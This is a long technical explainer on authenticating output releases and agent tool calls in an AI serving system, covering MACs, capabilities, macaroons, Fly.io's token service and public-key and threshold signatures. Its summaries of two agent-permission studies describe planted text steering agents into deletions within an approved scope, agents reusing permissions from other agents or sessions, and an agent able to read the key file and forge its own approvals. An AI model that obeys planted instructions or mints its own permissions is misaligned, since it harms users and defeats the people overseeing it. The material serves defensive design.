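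1. The key service sends epoch 8 keys to all the gates, which now accept both epochs.
2. When every gate has confirmed that it has the new keys, the validators start using epoch 8.
3. After the last epoch 7 authorisation has expired, 30 seconds later plus an allowance for differences between clocks, the gates refuse epoch 7 and delete its keys.

If the validators switched first, gates without the new keys would reject genuine releases. During the overlap, a gate has to read the epoch and the validator's number from the message before checking the tag, because it needs them to choose a key. This is safe if the gate uses them only to select from the keys it already holds, because a false value selects the wrong key and the tag check fails.

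In an emergency, the old and new epochs cannot overlap. If the provider is revoking access, the gates refuse epoch 7 immediately. If somebody has stolen gate 17, the key service must also withhold new keys from it. The provider can give the replacement machine a new number, such as 41, and tell the validators to stop addressing gate 17, so the other 39 gates can keep their keys.

### Two MAC designs for tool calls

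Two 2026 papers describe prototypes that attach a MAC to permissions for an AI agent, a model that acts by calling tools. In both, a program outside the model checks each call before carrying it out, much as a release gate would.

*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (Leong, 2026) describes a design in which the runtime, the program that runs the agent, issues a token before it calls the model. The token's HMAC-SHA-256 tag covers an identifier, the tool's name, the scope (such as a directory in which the agent may delete files), the issue and expiry times, and the issuer. The runtime never shows the token to the model. It checks the token against the tool and path in the model's tool call and marks the token as used.

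A variant of the token covers a hash of the call's arguments and a nonce. Leong presented 452 of these tokens again immediately after their first use, and the issuer refused all of them. The test shows that the record of used nonces worked within one running process, but it doesn't cover a restart or a second server. The prototype's keys exist only in that process, so a restart would invalidate the old tokens anyway. A production system with lasting keys would need an equally lasting record of nonces.

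Leong also ran 600 trials in which three commercial models could request deletions in a test file system. No call deleted a file outside the permitted directory. The checker refused 83 attempts to do so, including 34 in which the path appeared to be inside the directory but led outside it through a symbolic link, a file that points to another location. A check that read only the text of the path would have allowed all 34. A valid tag protected the name of the directory, but the checker still had to work out which file the call would delete.

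The MAC also can't show why the model requested an action. In 42 trials, the runtime held a valid token and planted text contained a request for a deletion inside the permitted directory. The checker allowed a deletion in 31 of these trials because each call was within the token's scope.

Separate tests of the agent's stored records, which also carry MACs, showed that a record dated 600 seconds in the future passed the freshness check because its calculated age was negative. Leong corrected this by rejecting records dated more than 5 seconds ahead. Only somebody with the key could have made such a record, but a gate should make the same check, because a validator with a wrong clock could otherwise issue authorisations that last far too long.

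Leong did not test key rotation, stolen keys, differences between parsers, or changes made between the check and the action. The prototype has no mechanism for rotating or revoking keys. The paper's second version, dated 20 October 2026, withdraws or narrows several claims from the first. No code or data accompany it, and nobody has independently replicated the results.

*Approval Laundering* (Wang, 2026), a working draft not yet submitted to a journal, is about coding agents that ask a person for permission and may then do something the permission didn't cover. Wang represents each permission as a token, which is an HMAC-SHA-256 tag over seven fields: the person who gave permission, the agent, the session, the tool, a hash of the arguments, the scope and the expiry time. One program issues the token and stores it outside the agent's conversation. A second program, the guard, recomputes the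 tag from the tool call it observes and looks for a matching token that has not expired or been revoked.

People often approve a pattern, such as any command that starts with "npm run test", before a particular command exists. The arguments field then contains a hash of the pattern, so the token permits every command that matches it. This resembles a validator approving a stream in advance, except that a release authorisation would also limit the quantity released.

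Wang ran the guard over records of 118 earlier runs of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The guard would have stopped all 18 runs in which one agent used a permission given to another, and all 20 in which an agent used a permission from a different session. Six live runs gave the same result. The evidence on sessions is weaker than it looks, because Wang invented the earlier session's identifier instead of recording two real sessions.

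The token did not help when an approved command had unapproved side effects. In one scenario, a project's own script added an extra file whenever the agent ran an approved command to save its work. This happened in 9 of 20 runs without the guard and would have happened in 8 with it. In those 8 runs, the command matched its approval exactly, and the extra file appeared in none of the seven fields.

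All of Wang's runs used permissions already on file. The code for live approvals creates a token without checking that a person has agreed, and Wang has not tested it from start to finish with a real approval.

The key's location is a more serious weakness. The issuer and the guard share the key through a file that the agent's own user account can read. The agent isn't given the key during a normal approval, but the operating system doesn't stop it from reading the file. An agent that obtained the key could create its own permissions, so while the key stays there, the agent is effectively inside the trust domain of the programs that are supposed to control it. Wang acknowledges this weakness, has not tested whether an agent would exploit it, and suggests a separate account, a secrets manager or a hardware-held key.

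### When a MAC is enough

A MAC is enough if the same party issues and checks the authorisation. Leong's runtime meets this condition, and so do the provider's validators and gates, if nobody outside their trust domain can read the keys. Das's suggestion that internal decisions can use MACs is therefore sound for this link. If the provider rents its machines and wants to prevent the cloud operator's administrators from approving releases, it can't rely on keys in ordinary memory, because those administrators could read them.

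Two parties can also share a MAC key if each accepts that the other could have created any authorisation. Suppose a provider's model writes a tool call for a program that a partner runs on its own files. The provider tags the call, and the partner's program checks the tag. The partner could forge a call, but it can already change its own files, so the key gives it no new power over them. The arrangement works as long as neither side might later need to prove who made a particular call. If the program could also spend the provider's money, the partner could spend it by forging calls.

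The partner must not hold a key that the gate accepts for log-probability responses, because it could then try to approve its own responses. The provider could give the auditor a separate MAC key used only for the list of releases, so that the auditor could check the list but not approve anything. However, Sönmez Turan and Brandão point out that the assurance from a MAC doesn't transfer to third parties. If the auditor showed a court a correctly tagged list of 101 releases, the provider could reply that the auditor had written it.

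## Handles and capability references

If the validator and the gate share protected memory, the provider can approve releases with a handle to a table row instead of a MAC. Security then depends on restricting write access to the table, because anyone who can write a row can approve a release.

For release 100, the validator checks the policy and raises the count as before, but then writes the eight fields into a row, marks the row unused and returns its handle to the worker. The worker sends the response and the handle to the gate. The gate finds the row, compares its fields with the actual release, changes the row from unused to consumed in one atomic operation and sends the response.

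With a MAC, the provider needs both a tag and a record of which reservations are unused. With a handle, one row serves both purposes. There is no key to steal and no encoded message that two programs could read differently. The validator can cancel the approval at any time before the release by deleting the row.

The gate should compare the fields before it consumes the row. Otherwise a worker could present somebody else's handle with a meaningless response and use up a genuine approval.

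This design is simplest when both components run on one machine. If the gate has to query the table over a network, an attacker could forge the reply "row 100 is valid" without altering the table. The provider then has to authenticate the connection, which requires a key after all.

### Why a row number is not enough

If the handles are row numbers, a compromised worker can guess them by trying 1, 2, 3 and so on. It gains little in the design above, because it would also need a response whose hash matches the row. The risk is greater if a row approves a batch that the validator hasn't seen, since the worker could attach its own output. It is also greater if the system stores finished outputs in protected memory and releases them to anyone who presents the handle. A guessed number could then trigger a payment that another worker was holding back until an earlier step finished.

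Operating systems can safely use small numbers as handles because they keep a separate table for each program. When a Unix program opens a file, the kernel (the core of the operating system) checks the program's permissions, records the open file in that program's table and returns a number such as 3, called the file descriptor. When the program later reads from 3, the kernel looks up row 3 of the same table. Another program that uses 3 reaches row 3 of its own table, or nothing if that row is empty. A serving system could do the same for its workers, provided that the gate determines for itself which worker is calling instead of relying on a worker number in the message.

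CHERI, a processor design from the University of Cambridge and SRI International, protects references in hardware. A CHERI capability is typically 128 bits long and holds a memory address, the limits of the region it covers and the permitted operations. The processor also keeps a marker bit that ordinary instructions can't set. If a program writes ordinary data over any part of the capability, the processor clears the bit and no longer accepts the capability. A program can narrow a capability's limits but can't widen them. Programs can also copy capabilities, so to revoke one, the system must either find every copy in memory or have the capability point to a table entry that the system can cancel.

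A reference that travels across a network usually has neither of these protections, so it has to be long and random. If there are 1,000 unused handles of 128 random bits each, an attacker making a million guesses a second would need about 10²² years on average to find one. The provider can also store only a hash of each handle, so that somebody who reads a backup of the table learns no working handles. The gate then hashes each value it receives and looks up the result in the table.

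Reusing row numbers can also make the gate look up the wrong approval. For example, row 17 might expire and the validator might assign its number to a new release before a delayed message arrives with the old handle. To prevent this, the handle can include a generation number, which the validator increases each time it reuses the row.

### Looking up a handle or reading a token

An authorisation with a MAC carries its own contents, so the gate can read them without a lookup. A random handle is smaller, at 16 bytes. The MAC version needs 32 bytes each for the output hash, a typical public key for the destination and a full HMAC-SHA-256 tag, plus space for the other fields. A handle is also easy to cancel, since the validator only has to change one row in a table. But the gate has to look up the handle for every release, and it can't release anything if the table is unreachable.

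OAuth, a widely used framework for giving one program limited access to a service on a user's behalf, allows both designs. An IETF draft on threats to OAuth lists simple revocation as an advantage of handles. *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) specifies how a service can look up a token that it can't interpret itself. The service sends the token to the authorisation server and receives a short reply. If the reply contains `"active": true`, this generally means that the server issued the token and that the token hasn't expired or been revoked. The reply may also state the token's scope, its expiry time and the service it is meant for.

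If a token is expired, revoked or unknown, the server replies with "active": false and should give no reason, so that it reveals no more about its records than necessary. The service also has to authenticate itself before querying the server, because otherwise attackers could use the server to test guessed tokens.

A release gate could query the validator in much the same way, but introspection alone would not enforce single use. If two gates queried the same token at the same moment, both would receive "true". The release table therefore needs an operation that checks a row and consumes it in one step.

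Richer allows services to cache replies, but a cached reply may be out of date. If a service caches a reply for 30 seconds, a revoked token may keep working for up to 30 seconds. Caching would be a bigger problem for single-use releases, because a worker could reuse the same handle until the cached reply expired.

Self-contained tokens are popular partly because they avoid the lookup. This helps less for releases, because the gate still has to check whether anyone has already used the authorisation. If each authorisation names one gate, that gate can keep the record of use itself. It can then keep sending approved outputs while the validator is down, as long as it can still read the current epoch. With handles, the gate could do this only if the handle table stayed available when the validator failed.

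### Amoeba's sparse capabilities

A capability can also carry its own permissions while the server stores one small secret per object. Amoeba, a distributed operating system from the 1980s, worked this way. Mullender, one of its designers, described an Amoeba capability as a 128-bit structure with enough randomness and cryptography to prevent guessing or forgery. He had published the method with Tanenbaum and van Renesse in the 1986 paper *Using Sparse Capabilities in a Distributed Operating System*. The capabilities are "sparse" because valid ones make up a tiny fraction of all possible 128-bit values.

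In Amoeba's standard format, 48 bits identify the server, 24 the object and 8 the permitted operations. The remaining 48 bits are a check number. The server stores a random number C for each object, and the owner's capability contains C as its check number. To make a restricted version, the owner combines C with the new rights and applies a one-way function f, which nobody can practically reverse:

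check = f(C ⊕ rights)

The server looks up C, repeats the calculation with the rights written in the capability and compares the result with the capability's check number. If the holder of a read-only capability switches on the bit for writing, the check number no longer matches. The server needs only one secret per object, however many restricted versions exist. But the holder of a read-only capability doesn't know C, so under this scheme they can't restrict the capability further without asking the server.

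The check number is also short by modern standards. An attacker making a million guesses a second would find the right one for a particular object in about four and a half years on average.

### A macaroon with two restrictions

Macaroons let any holder narrow a permission without contacting the server. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014) introduced them for cloud services in *Macaroons* and traced the idea to Amoeba. A macaroon consists of an identifier, a list of restrictions called caveats, and one HMAC tag.

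Suppose the validator gives an approval to a scheduler, a program outside the trust domain that divides work among the workers. The validator and the gate share a root key K, which they use only for this partner. The validator picks a random identifier n and computes:

T₀ = HMAC(K, n)

T₁ = HMAC(T₀, "class = log probabilities")

The scheduler receives n, the restriction and T₁. It wants worker 12 to send no more than 500 tokens, so it uses T₁ as the key for another HMAC:

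T₂ = HMAC(T₁, "tokens ≤ 500")

The worker receives n, both restrictions and T₂, but not T₁. The gate recomputes all three values from K and the text it has received, and compares its T₂ with the worker's. It then checks that the release meets both restrictions.

To remove the 500-token limit or raise it to 5,000, the worker would have to present T₁, which it can't work out from T₂ because HMAC doesn't reveal its key. The worker can use T₂ to add "tokens ≤ 5,000", but the 500-token limit would still apply because the gate enforces every restriction in the list. It could also add "tokens ≤ 50" before passing the macaroon to another program. Birgisson and colleagues call this narrowing attenuation.

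*Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials* (López-Alt, 2013) formally defines this protection. An attacker may request any number of macaroons and extensions of them. The attacker wins by producing a valid macaroon that is neither one they received nor an extension of one, so removing a restriction counts as a forgery. López-Alt proved that the chained construction meets this definition if the outputs of the underlying function look random to anyone without the key. The protection depends on worker 12 not obtaining the scheduler's macaroon, which contains T₁ and grants the wider permission.

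The gate should refuse any macaroon that has no restrictions, because T₀ on its own permits everything. A macaroon that limits only the class and length can also become dangerous if the provider later serves a more sensitive model through the same gate, because it will cover that model too. Birgisson and colleagues describe a read-only storage service that later adds a delete operation. They suggest refusing the new operation to old macaroons, or restricting each macaroon to one version of the service.

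A macaroon's restrictions can't count how many times it is used, so a worker could present the 500-token macaroon ten times and send 5,000 tokens, with each release inside the limit. The gate therefore needs a record of what the partner has received, which it can keep under the identifier n. Every macaroon derived from the original has the same n, so one worker could use up an allowance meant for several. Das accepts that any shared allowance has this weakness and recommends giving each customer or model its own.

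### Requiring a second approver

The gate can't check some restrictions itself. For example, the provider may want a member of its security team to approve release 100. A third-party caveat makes a macaroon valid only when another macaroon accompanies it as proof that the approver has agreed. If T is the macaroon's current tag, it works like this:

1. The validator chooses a new random key R.
2. It encrypts R together with the condition, "a security officer approves release 100", so that only the approval service can read them. The result is the ticket.
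3. It encrypts R a second time, with T as the key. The gate can recompute T from K and so recover R.
4. It adds both encrypted values to the macaroon as a new restriction and computes the next tag from T as usual.
5. The worker takes the ticket to the approval service. If an officer agrees, the service issues a second macaroon, the discharge, with R as its root key. The service can add restrictions of its own, such as expiry after 60 seconds.
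6. The worker presents both macaroons. The gate recovers R and checks both chains of tags.

The gate and the approval service need no shared key or prior arrangement. The worker should bind the discharge to the main macaroon before sending it, for example by replacing the discharge's tag with a hash of both tags. Birgisson and colleagues require this step because a service that received an unbound discharge by mistake could reuse it elsewhere.

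A third-party caveat constrains the worker but not the validator. The validator holds R, so it could create the discharge itself, and it holds K, so it could also omit the caveat. To protect the provider against a compromised validator, the gate must have its own rule requiring two approvals and must check the officer's approval with a key that the validator can't use to forge that approval.

### Fly.io's deployment

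Fly.io, a cloud company that runs customers' programs on its own servers, uses macaroons to control access to its platform. The main difficulty, Ptacek (2024) explains in *Macaroons Escalated Quickly*, is that a server that can check a macaroon can also create one, as with any MAC. Fly.io has thousands of servers and didn't want all of them to be able to create tokens. Public-key variants of macaroons, and the related design Biscuit, avoid this problem by letting a server check tokens without being able to create them.

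Fly.io kept HMAC but split the check between servers. An isolated service holds the keys and checks only the tags. Other servers can evaluate the restrictions, which depend on the details of each request and change more often. An AI provider with 40 gates could do the same. Each gate would compare the fields with the actual release but send the tag to a small checking service. An attacker who took over one gate would not find a root key there that could approve releases at the others.

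Ptacek (2025), in *Operationalizing Macaroons*, reports that the checking service, tkdb, is about 5,000 lines of code and runs on isolated hardware in the United States, Europe and Australia. Its database is only a couple of dozen megabytes, mostly revocation lists, and holds one root key for each customer organisation. Only a handful of many thousands of machines have the credentials to request a new token. Ptacek writes that the token system had needed no incident intervention for more than a year. These are the company's own figures.

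Fly.io's servers cache tkdb's results and handle over 98% of checks without contacting it. Once tkdb has confirmed a macaroon that ends in T₁, a server can check any narrower version by computing the remaining HMACs itself. A thief who copied the cache would get only permissions that had already been presented to that server. Caching would help less with single-use release authorisations, since each would be new to the cache unless it was derived from a parent the gate had already checked.

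Fly.io revokes a macaroon by adding its identifier to a list, which also revokes every version derived from it. The servers regularly poll tkdb for new revocations and remove the affected entries from their caches. If a server loses contact with tkdb for too long, it empties its cache and has to send every token to tkdb again.

Fly.io also had to protect the replies from tkdb. Early versions sent them through a messaging system that the security team didn't trust, where an attacker could have forged a reply approving a token. The company therefore used Noise, a framework for encrypted connections, so that the servers could verify tkdb's identity.

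Fly.io uses third-party caveats for logins. A customer's permissions token works only with a discharge from the login service, so someone who steals only that token can't use it. Ptacek also suggests that customers could add rules requiring two people's approval once the company improves its tools for this. He reports that customers have so far made little use of the option to edit their tokens.

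Programs that restart on their own can't wait for a person to log in. For these, tkdb first checks that the requester has a valid login, then issues a version of the token without the login requirement or the expiry date. It can remove restrictions because it holds the root key. The recipient can then restrict the token to a single virtual machine. *Dynamic Machine metadata*, a post on Fly.io's forum, explains that Fly.io checks this restriction using the request's network address, which shows which machine sent it because the company assigns every machine's address. A stolen token therefore can't be used on another machine.

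### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that misuses its legitimate authority because someone without that authority induced it to. Norm Hardy described the classic case in 1988. A compiler had permission to write usage statistics in a system directory that also held the billing records. A user asked the compiler for debugging output and named the billing file as the destination. The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the records.

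The system had checked the compiler's permissions, not the user's. With capabilities, the user would have had to open the output file and pass its file descriptor to the compiler, and the kernel would have refused to open the billing file for that user. The compiler would have used its own descriptor for the statistics and the user's for the output.

A release gate can make the same mistake because it can read every finished response and write to every customer's connection. Suppose a worker requests that buffer 17 be sent to connection 5. If the gate checks only its own access, the customer on connection 5 may receive another customer's response. Requiring a capability for the buffer and another for the connection limits the worker to buffers and connections for which it already holds capabilities. However, a worker that serves two customers holds capabilities for both and could still send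 one customer's response to the other. The release authorisation prevents this by pairing the response with its destination in one row.

Fly.io faced a similar risk with customers' secrets, such as database passwords. A program on each server has to read these secrets when it starts a customer's machine. If its token covered all customers, a false request could make it fetch anyone's secrets. So Fly.io added a third-party caveat to the token, and tkdb issues the discharge only if the program also presents proof of permission for that customer's organisation. Ptacek describes this as a way to limit each server's access, but it also makes the program harder to confuse.

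Capabilities help less when a component legitimately holds several and chooses among them based on untrusted text. An AI agent that can read e-mail and make payments might use a valid capability to carry out a payment request in a stranger's message, as with the planted deletion requests in Leong's trials. The provider can reduce the damage by limiting the payment capability to one payee and a small sum, or by withholding it while the agent reads messages from strangers.

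## Public-key signatures

A digital signature lets a gate check an authorisation without being able to create one, because the validator keeps the private key to itself.

Ed25519, a widely used signature method published in 2011, works with points on an elliptic curve. The points are the solutions of a particular equation, and a fixed rule adds any two to give a third. Everyone starts from the same public point, B. Adding together *a* copies of B gives the point *a*B. A computer can do this in a few hundred steps even if *a* has more than 70 digits, because it can double repeatedly to get 2B, 4B, 8B and so on. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from *a*B to *a* on an ordinary computer.

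To create its keys, the validator picks 32 random bytes and hashes them with SHA-512, which gives 64 bytes. Half of these become the secret number a. The other half, p, is a second secret that the validator uses only while signing. The public key is the point A = aB. The validator then signs the authorisation m for release 100 as follows:

1. It hashes p followed by m to get a secret number r, the nonce, and computes the point R = rB.
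2. It hashes R, A and m together to get a number k.
3. It computes S = r + k × a, keeping only the remainder after division by a fixed prime number.
4. It sends m to the gate with the signature, which consists of R and S.

The gate computes k itself from R, A and m, and accepts the signature if S × B = R + k × A. The two sides are equal for a genuine signature because (r + ka)B is the same point as rB + k(aB).

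A forger could choose S and k first and calculate an R that satisfies the equation, but the hash that includes that R would almost certainly not equal k. The signature also doesn't reveal a, because S combines a with r, which is secret and different for every message.

### Three key pairs for 40 gates

In the example with 3 validators and 40 gates, each validator can have its own key pair. The safest arrangement of MAC keys needed 120 secrets, one for each combination of validator and gate.

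| | 120 MAC keys | 3 signature key pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Secret keys in the system | 120 | 3 |
| What each gate holds | 3 secret keys | 3 public keys |
| Components that can mint for gate 17 | The 3 validators and gate 17 | The 3 validators |
| What keys stolen from gate 17 can approve | Releases at gate 17 | Nothing |
| What keys stolen from one validator can approve | Releases at all 40 gates | Releases at all 40 gates |
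| What a new gate 41 needs | 3 new secret keys | A copy of the 3 public keys |

Signatures are only modestly more secure than separate MAC keys, because with separate keys, those stolen from gate 17 are already useless at other gates. The larger benefit is that the system is easier to run. If somebody steals gate 17, the provider doesn't have to replace any signing keys. If somebody takes over a validator, the provider tells the gates to delete that validator's public key and keeps using the other two.

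Signatures also lose an automatic protection of separate MAC keys, which make each approval valid at only one gate. All 40 gates accept the same signature, so a worker could present one approval at every gate unless the authorisation names its gate or the gates share a record of used reservations.

### Evidence for the auditor

If the validator signs the auditor's list of releases instead of protecting it with a MAC, the provider can't claim that the auditor wrote the list, because signing requires the private key and the auditor has only the public key. The auditor should obtain that public key before any dispute begins and keep proof of where it came from, or the provider could deny that the key was its own.

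The validator can make later tampering with a signed list easier to detect by numbering each entry and including the hash of the previous one. If the provider shows the auditor and the partner different entries numbered 100, the two signatures together prove that the validator signed conflicting records. However, no check on the list will find a release that the validator never recorded.

A person can sign approvals too. *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026), a June 2026 Internet-Draft from the company behind the design, proposes that a named approver sign each high-risk action by an AI agent before it happens. The signature covers a hash of the action, the policy, a nonce and a period of validity. Anyone who receives the record can check it without contacting the company. This would suit the security officer who has to approve release 100, since the validator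 couldn't forge the officer's signature.

Neither signature proves that the signer meant to approve what it covers. A validator with a faulty rule signs whatever that rule allows, and an officer may approve a payment after seeing a different amount on the screen. A valid signature also doesn't make a malicious tool call any less harmful.

Someone who steals a private key can also produce valid signatures. Attackers broke into the website of Keystone, which makes devices for storing cryptocurrency keys, and stole the key it used to authenticate its products. According to The Hacker News' *Keystone to Destroy 18,835 Hardware Wallets After Hackers Steal Device Verification Key* (2026), counterfeit devices could then pass the company's verification. The provider would have the same problem if somebody copied a validator's private key. It could make the gates reject new forgeries by removing the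 matching public key from them, but the auditor could not tell forged list entries from genuine ones unless somebody outside the provider had recorded when each entry appeared. The provider could also disown an embarrassing entry by blaming it on a real or invented theft.

### Repeated nonces and guessable keys

ECDSA, an older signature method that is also based on elliptic curves, fails completely if the signer uses a nonce twice. Its signature contains a number x, taken from the point rB, and a number s:

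s = (h + x × a) / r

Here h is the hash of the message, and the division is again arithmetic with remainders. If the validator signs two messages with the same r, both signatures contain the same x, so an attacker can spot the repeat. Subtracting one equation from the other removes a:

r = (h₁ − h₂) / (s₁ − s₂)

Everything on the right-hand side is public, so an attacker can compute r. The equation for s₁ then gives them the signing key a, and they can sign anything. In 2010, hackers recovered a signing key for Sony's PlayStation 3 this way, because Sony had used the same nonce for every signature.

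An attacker can recover a private key even when the signatures' nonces are only partly predictable. Хакер's *Критическая уязвимость в Zilliqa позволяет похищать приватные ключи* (2026) describes a fault in software for signing transactions in the cryptocurrency Zilliqa on Ledger hardware wallets. The program generated a good 256-bit nonce but copied the wrong 32 bytes of it, so the first 64 bits were always zero. Each signature therefore leaked 64 bits. Four signatures leak as many bits as a 256-bit key contains, and an attacker with five can calculate the key in seconds on ordinary hardware. The fault had been there since 2019, and the developers found it only after an attack in July 2026. Keeping the key inside a hardware wallet didn't help, because the signatures leaked it. A software update won't protect an account that has already published five of these signatures.

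The defence is to calculate the nonce from the message and a secret, as Ed25519 does in step 1. Different messages then get different nonces even if the machine's random number generator fails. Programmers can calculate ECDSA nonces in the same way. A hardware fault can still reveal a if it corrupts k while the validator signs the same message a second time, because the two signatures then share r but have different values of k. Some libraries add fresh random bytes to the nonce hash so that even a repeated message gets a new nonce.

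The private key also has to be hard to guess. According to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), eMudhra, an Indian company that issues certificates for websites, created eight signing keys in April 2025 that were tiny numbers. One was 4, and the largest was 237. To find them, an attacker only had to compute multiples of the curve's base point B (1B, 2B, 3B and so on) until one matched the public key. A researcher proved he had the keys by signing "We have a problem here – Wayne" with each of them.

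Ed25519's hashing step would have hidden the small numbers but not fixed the problem, because an attacker could hash 1, 2, 3 and so on just as easily. The validator should take its 32 bytes from the operating system's random number generator. The provider should test the finished key-generation program, including how it copies those bytes.

### Confused algorithms and substituted keys

Some token formats let the sender state which algorithm protects the token. The best known is the JSON Web Token (JWT), whose header contains the algorithm's name. Suppose a gate holds the validator's public key and passes it to a library function, verify(token, key), that follows the header. An attacker can then forge an approval:

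1. The attacker writes a false authorisation and puts "HMAC" in the header.
2. They compute an HMAC tag, using the bytes of the public key as the secret key.
3. The gate's library reads "HMAC" in the header, computes a tag with the same bytes and accepts the token.

The attacker needs only the public key, which the provider may have published. Latacora cites this attack as an old kind of bug that JWT revived, and objects that a program must interpret the token to determine how to check it. The format also permits tokens whose header sets the algorithm to "none", and some early libraries accepted them without a signature.

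To prevent both attacks, the gate's own configuration should tie each key to one algorithm. The token may contain a key's number, but the gate ignores any information in the token about the algorithm. Programmers can also give public keys and MAC keys different types, so that code that confuses them won't compile. These precautions matter to a provider that uses MACs between its own components and signatures for the auditor, because its software contains both kinds of check.

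An attacker who can replace a public key in the gate with their own can forge approvals without breaking the signature scheme. Because there are only three validators, the provider can build their public keys into the gate's software and sign each new version with a key kept offline. The programs that handle customers' requests should have no permission to change the stored keys, and the gate should report a hash of its key list so that the provider notices any change.

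Larger systems often use certificates, which are signed statements that a public key belongs to a certain party. The gate needs to store only the public key of the certificate authority that signs them, so new validators can start work without any change at the gates. However, anyone who obtains the authority's private key can create a validator that all the gates will accept. An attacker with the keys of eMudhra, a certificate authority, could have issued a certificate for any website.

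### Macaroons with public keys

Signatures can also remove the main drawback of macaroons, which is that a gate able to check a macaroon can also create one. In López-Alt's publicly verifiable version, the validator issues macaroons with a private key and the gate checks them with a public key. A chain of signatures replaces the chain of HMAC tags, and each holder passes on a fresh private key that the next holder can use to add restrictions.

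Geoffroy Couprie co-created Biscuit, the best-known token of this kind, for the French hosting company Clever Cloud. The company had been using macaroons, but sharing their secret with every service that had to check one had become unwieldy, he explained in Security Cryptography Whatever's *Biscuits with Geoffroy Couprie* (2022), a podcast interview. For an approval that goes through a scheduler to worker 12, Biscuit works like this:

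1. The validator creates a new key pair, number 1. With its root private key, it signs a block containing "class = log probabilities" and public key 1. It gives the scheduler the signed block and private key 1.
2. The scheduler creates key pair 2. With private key 1, it signs a block containing "tokens ≤ 500" and public key 2. It gives the worker both blocks and private key 2, but not private key 1.
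3. The gate checks the first block with the validator's public key and the second with public key 1. It also checks that the worker has private key 2.

If the worker removes the 500-token block, the chain ends at public key 1, and the worker can't show it has the matching private key. López-Alt's version ends with a similar check, in which the holder signs the macaroon's identifier with the last private key in the chain. Without this check, the worker could remove the last restriction, because every shorter chain also consists of valid signatures.

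If implemented literally, López-Alt's construction gives the next holder the same private key that signs the new restriction. Worker 12 could therefore use that key to sign "tokens ≤ 5,000" and replace the 500-token limit. Biscuit avoids this because the scheduler signs the restriction with private key 1, which the worker never gets.

Biscuit's designers tried several more elaborate schemes before settling on a plain series of Ed25519 signatures, which was faster and easier to understand. Their first scheme used pairings, an operation on elliptic curves that can merge several signatures into one, but the library they started with took 30 milliseconds to check a token with three blocks. They abandoned another after Couprie found a serious vulnerability in it. Biscuit 1.0 used a third, which was fast enough, but programmers found it too complicated to implement in other languages.

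This history supports Latacora's case for symmetric tokens. The firm describes public-key cryptography as much slower and much more error-prone, and advises against it unless requests are infrequent and will stay so. A release gate may have to check every response, which counts against using signatures. HMAC can also be implemented badly, for example by comparing tags carelessly, but it needs no nonce, so a faulty random number generator can't cause its tags to reveal the key.

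Biscuit also adds complexity outside the cryptography. Its restrictions are written in Datalog, a logic language, so every gate has to run a Datalog interpreter. Couprie uses Datalog to standardise the encoding, because macaroons leave each service to invent its own, which programs in different languages then have to interpret in the same way. Each block also adds a public key and a signature to the token, which Couprie tries to keep under a kilobyte. In return, every block has a unique identifier, and revoking a block also revokes every token derived from it.

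Fly.io's separate checking service gives much the same protection with HMAC, as long as the other servers can reach it or have cached a recent result. Biscuit makes more sense if another company has to check the tokens, or if the gates must keep working when they lose contact with the provider's central service.

### Requiring two validators to agree

One compromised validator can sign anything. The provider can guard against this by having the gates require valid signatures from two of the three validators. This is simple and works with any signature method, and the auditor can see which validators approved each release.

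A threshold signature does the same with one signature and one public key. The provider splits the private key a into three shares, any two of which are enough to sign. Suppose, with unrealistically small numbers, that a is 42. The provider picks a random number, 17, and adds it to a once, twice and three times to get shares of 59, 76 and 93. One share alone reveals nothing about a, but twice the first share minus the second gives 118 − 76 = 42.

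The validators never need to reconstruct a, because Ed25519's formula S = r + k × a is a sum. Validator 1 contributes k × 2 × 59 and validator 2 subtracts k × 76, which leaves k × 42. Each validator also contributes a secret nonce, and they build r from these nonces. The gate receives an ordinary Ed25519 signature and checks it in the usual way. FROST, a protocol that an IETF sister organisation published in 2024, specifies the details, including protection against a validator that tries to mix contributions from different signing sessions.

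Nonces need more care here than in ordinary Ed25519. If validator 1 calculated its nonce from the message, a dishonest validator 2 could ask for the same message to be signed twice and change its own contribution the second time. That would change k while validator 1's nonce stayed the same, and the two replies would reveal validator 1's share. Each validator must therefore pick a fresh random nonce for every signing attempt.

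Two approvals help only if the validators decide independently. If validator 2 signs whatever validator 1 has signed, an attacker needs to compromise only validator 1. Each validator should check the policy and the allowance itself, preferably with software and administrators that don't share weaknesses. An auditor can't tell from a threshold signature which two validators took part, so two separate signatures are usually better for auditing.

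### Quantum computers

A large enough quantum computer could use Peter Shor's 1994 algorithm to calculate the private key a from the public key A, which would let an attacker forge both Ed25519 and ECDSA signatures. In March 2026, researchers at Google estimated that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, could break a 256-bit elliptic-curve key. The final part of the calculation would take about nine minutes once the attacker knew the public key, according to *Bitcoin und Quantencomputer* (2026), a German financial news article. IonQ, which builds quantum computers, has modelled an attack that would take almost 26 days with 20,000 qubits.

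No such machine exists. *Quantum Computing in November 2026* (Heffernan, 2026), an article that also promotes a post-quantum product, gives 98 qubits for Quantinuum's Helios and 120 for IBM's Nighthawk. Comparing these counts directly with the estimates is misleading, because the estimates assume different kinds of qubit and error rates that engineers have yet to achieve at that scale.

HMAC-SHA-256 is much less exposed to quantum attacks. The best known one is a faster search through the possible keys, which would still need about 2¹²⁸ steps for a 256-bit key. MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines* reports that NIST expects its approved symmetric methods to remain adequate if they offer at least 128 bits of security today. The provider can therefore keep its MACs between validators and gates, but if it uses public-key encryption to deliver the keys,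 it may have to change the delivery method.

If a release authorisation expires after 30 seconds, an attacker who records today's signatures gains nothing by breaking the key in 2036. The provider still has to replace its signature method before an attacker has a quantum computer that can break the key and forge new authorisations. The short expiry doesn't give the provider more time to do this, because the attacker works on the public key, which may stay in use for months. Changing the key every five minutes would be faster than Google's nine-minute estimate for breaking one, but the gates would need another signature to verify each new key, and that signature would have to resist quantum attack.

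The auditor's list has to stay convincing for much longer. If the validator signs it with Ed25519 in 2026 and a dispute reaches court in 2036, someone with a quantum computer might by then be able to forge a different list with a valid signature and a 2026 date. The court couldn't tell which list was genuine from the signatures alone. The provider can avoid this by signing the list with a post-quantum method now. It can also have an independent party record the list's SHA-256 hash and renew that record with a stronger signature before the old signature becomes unsafe.

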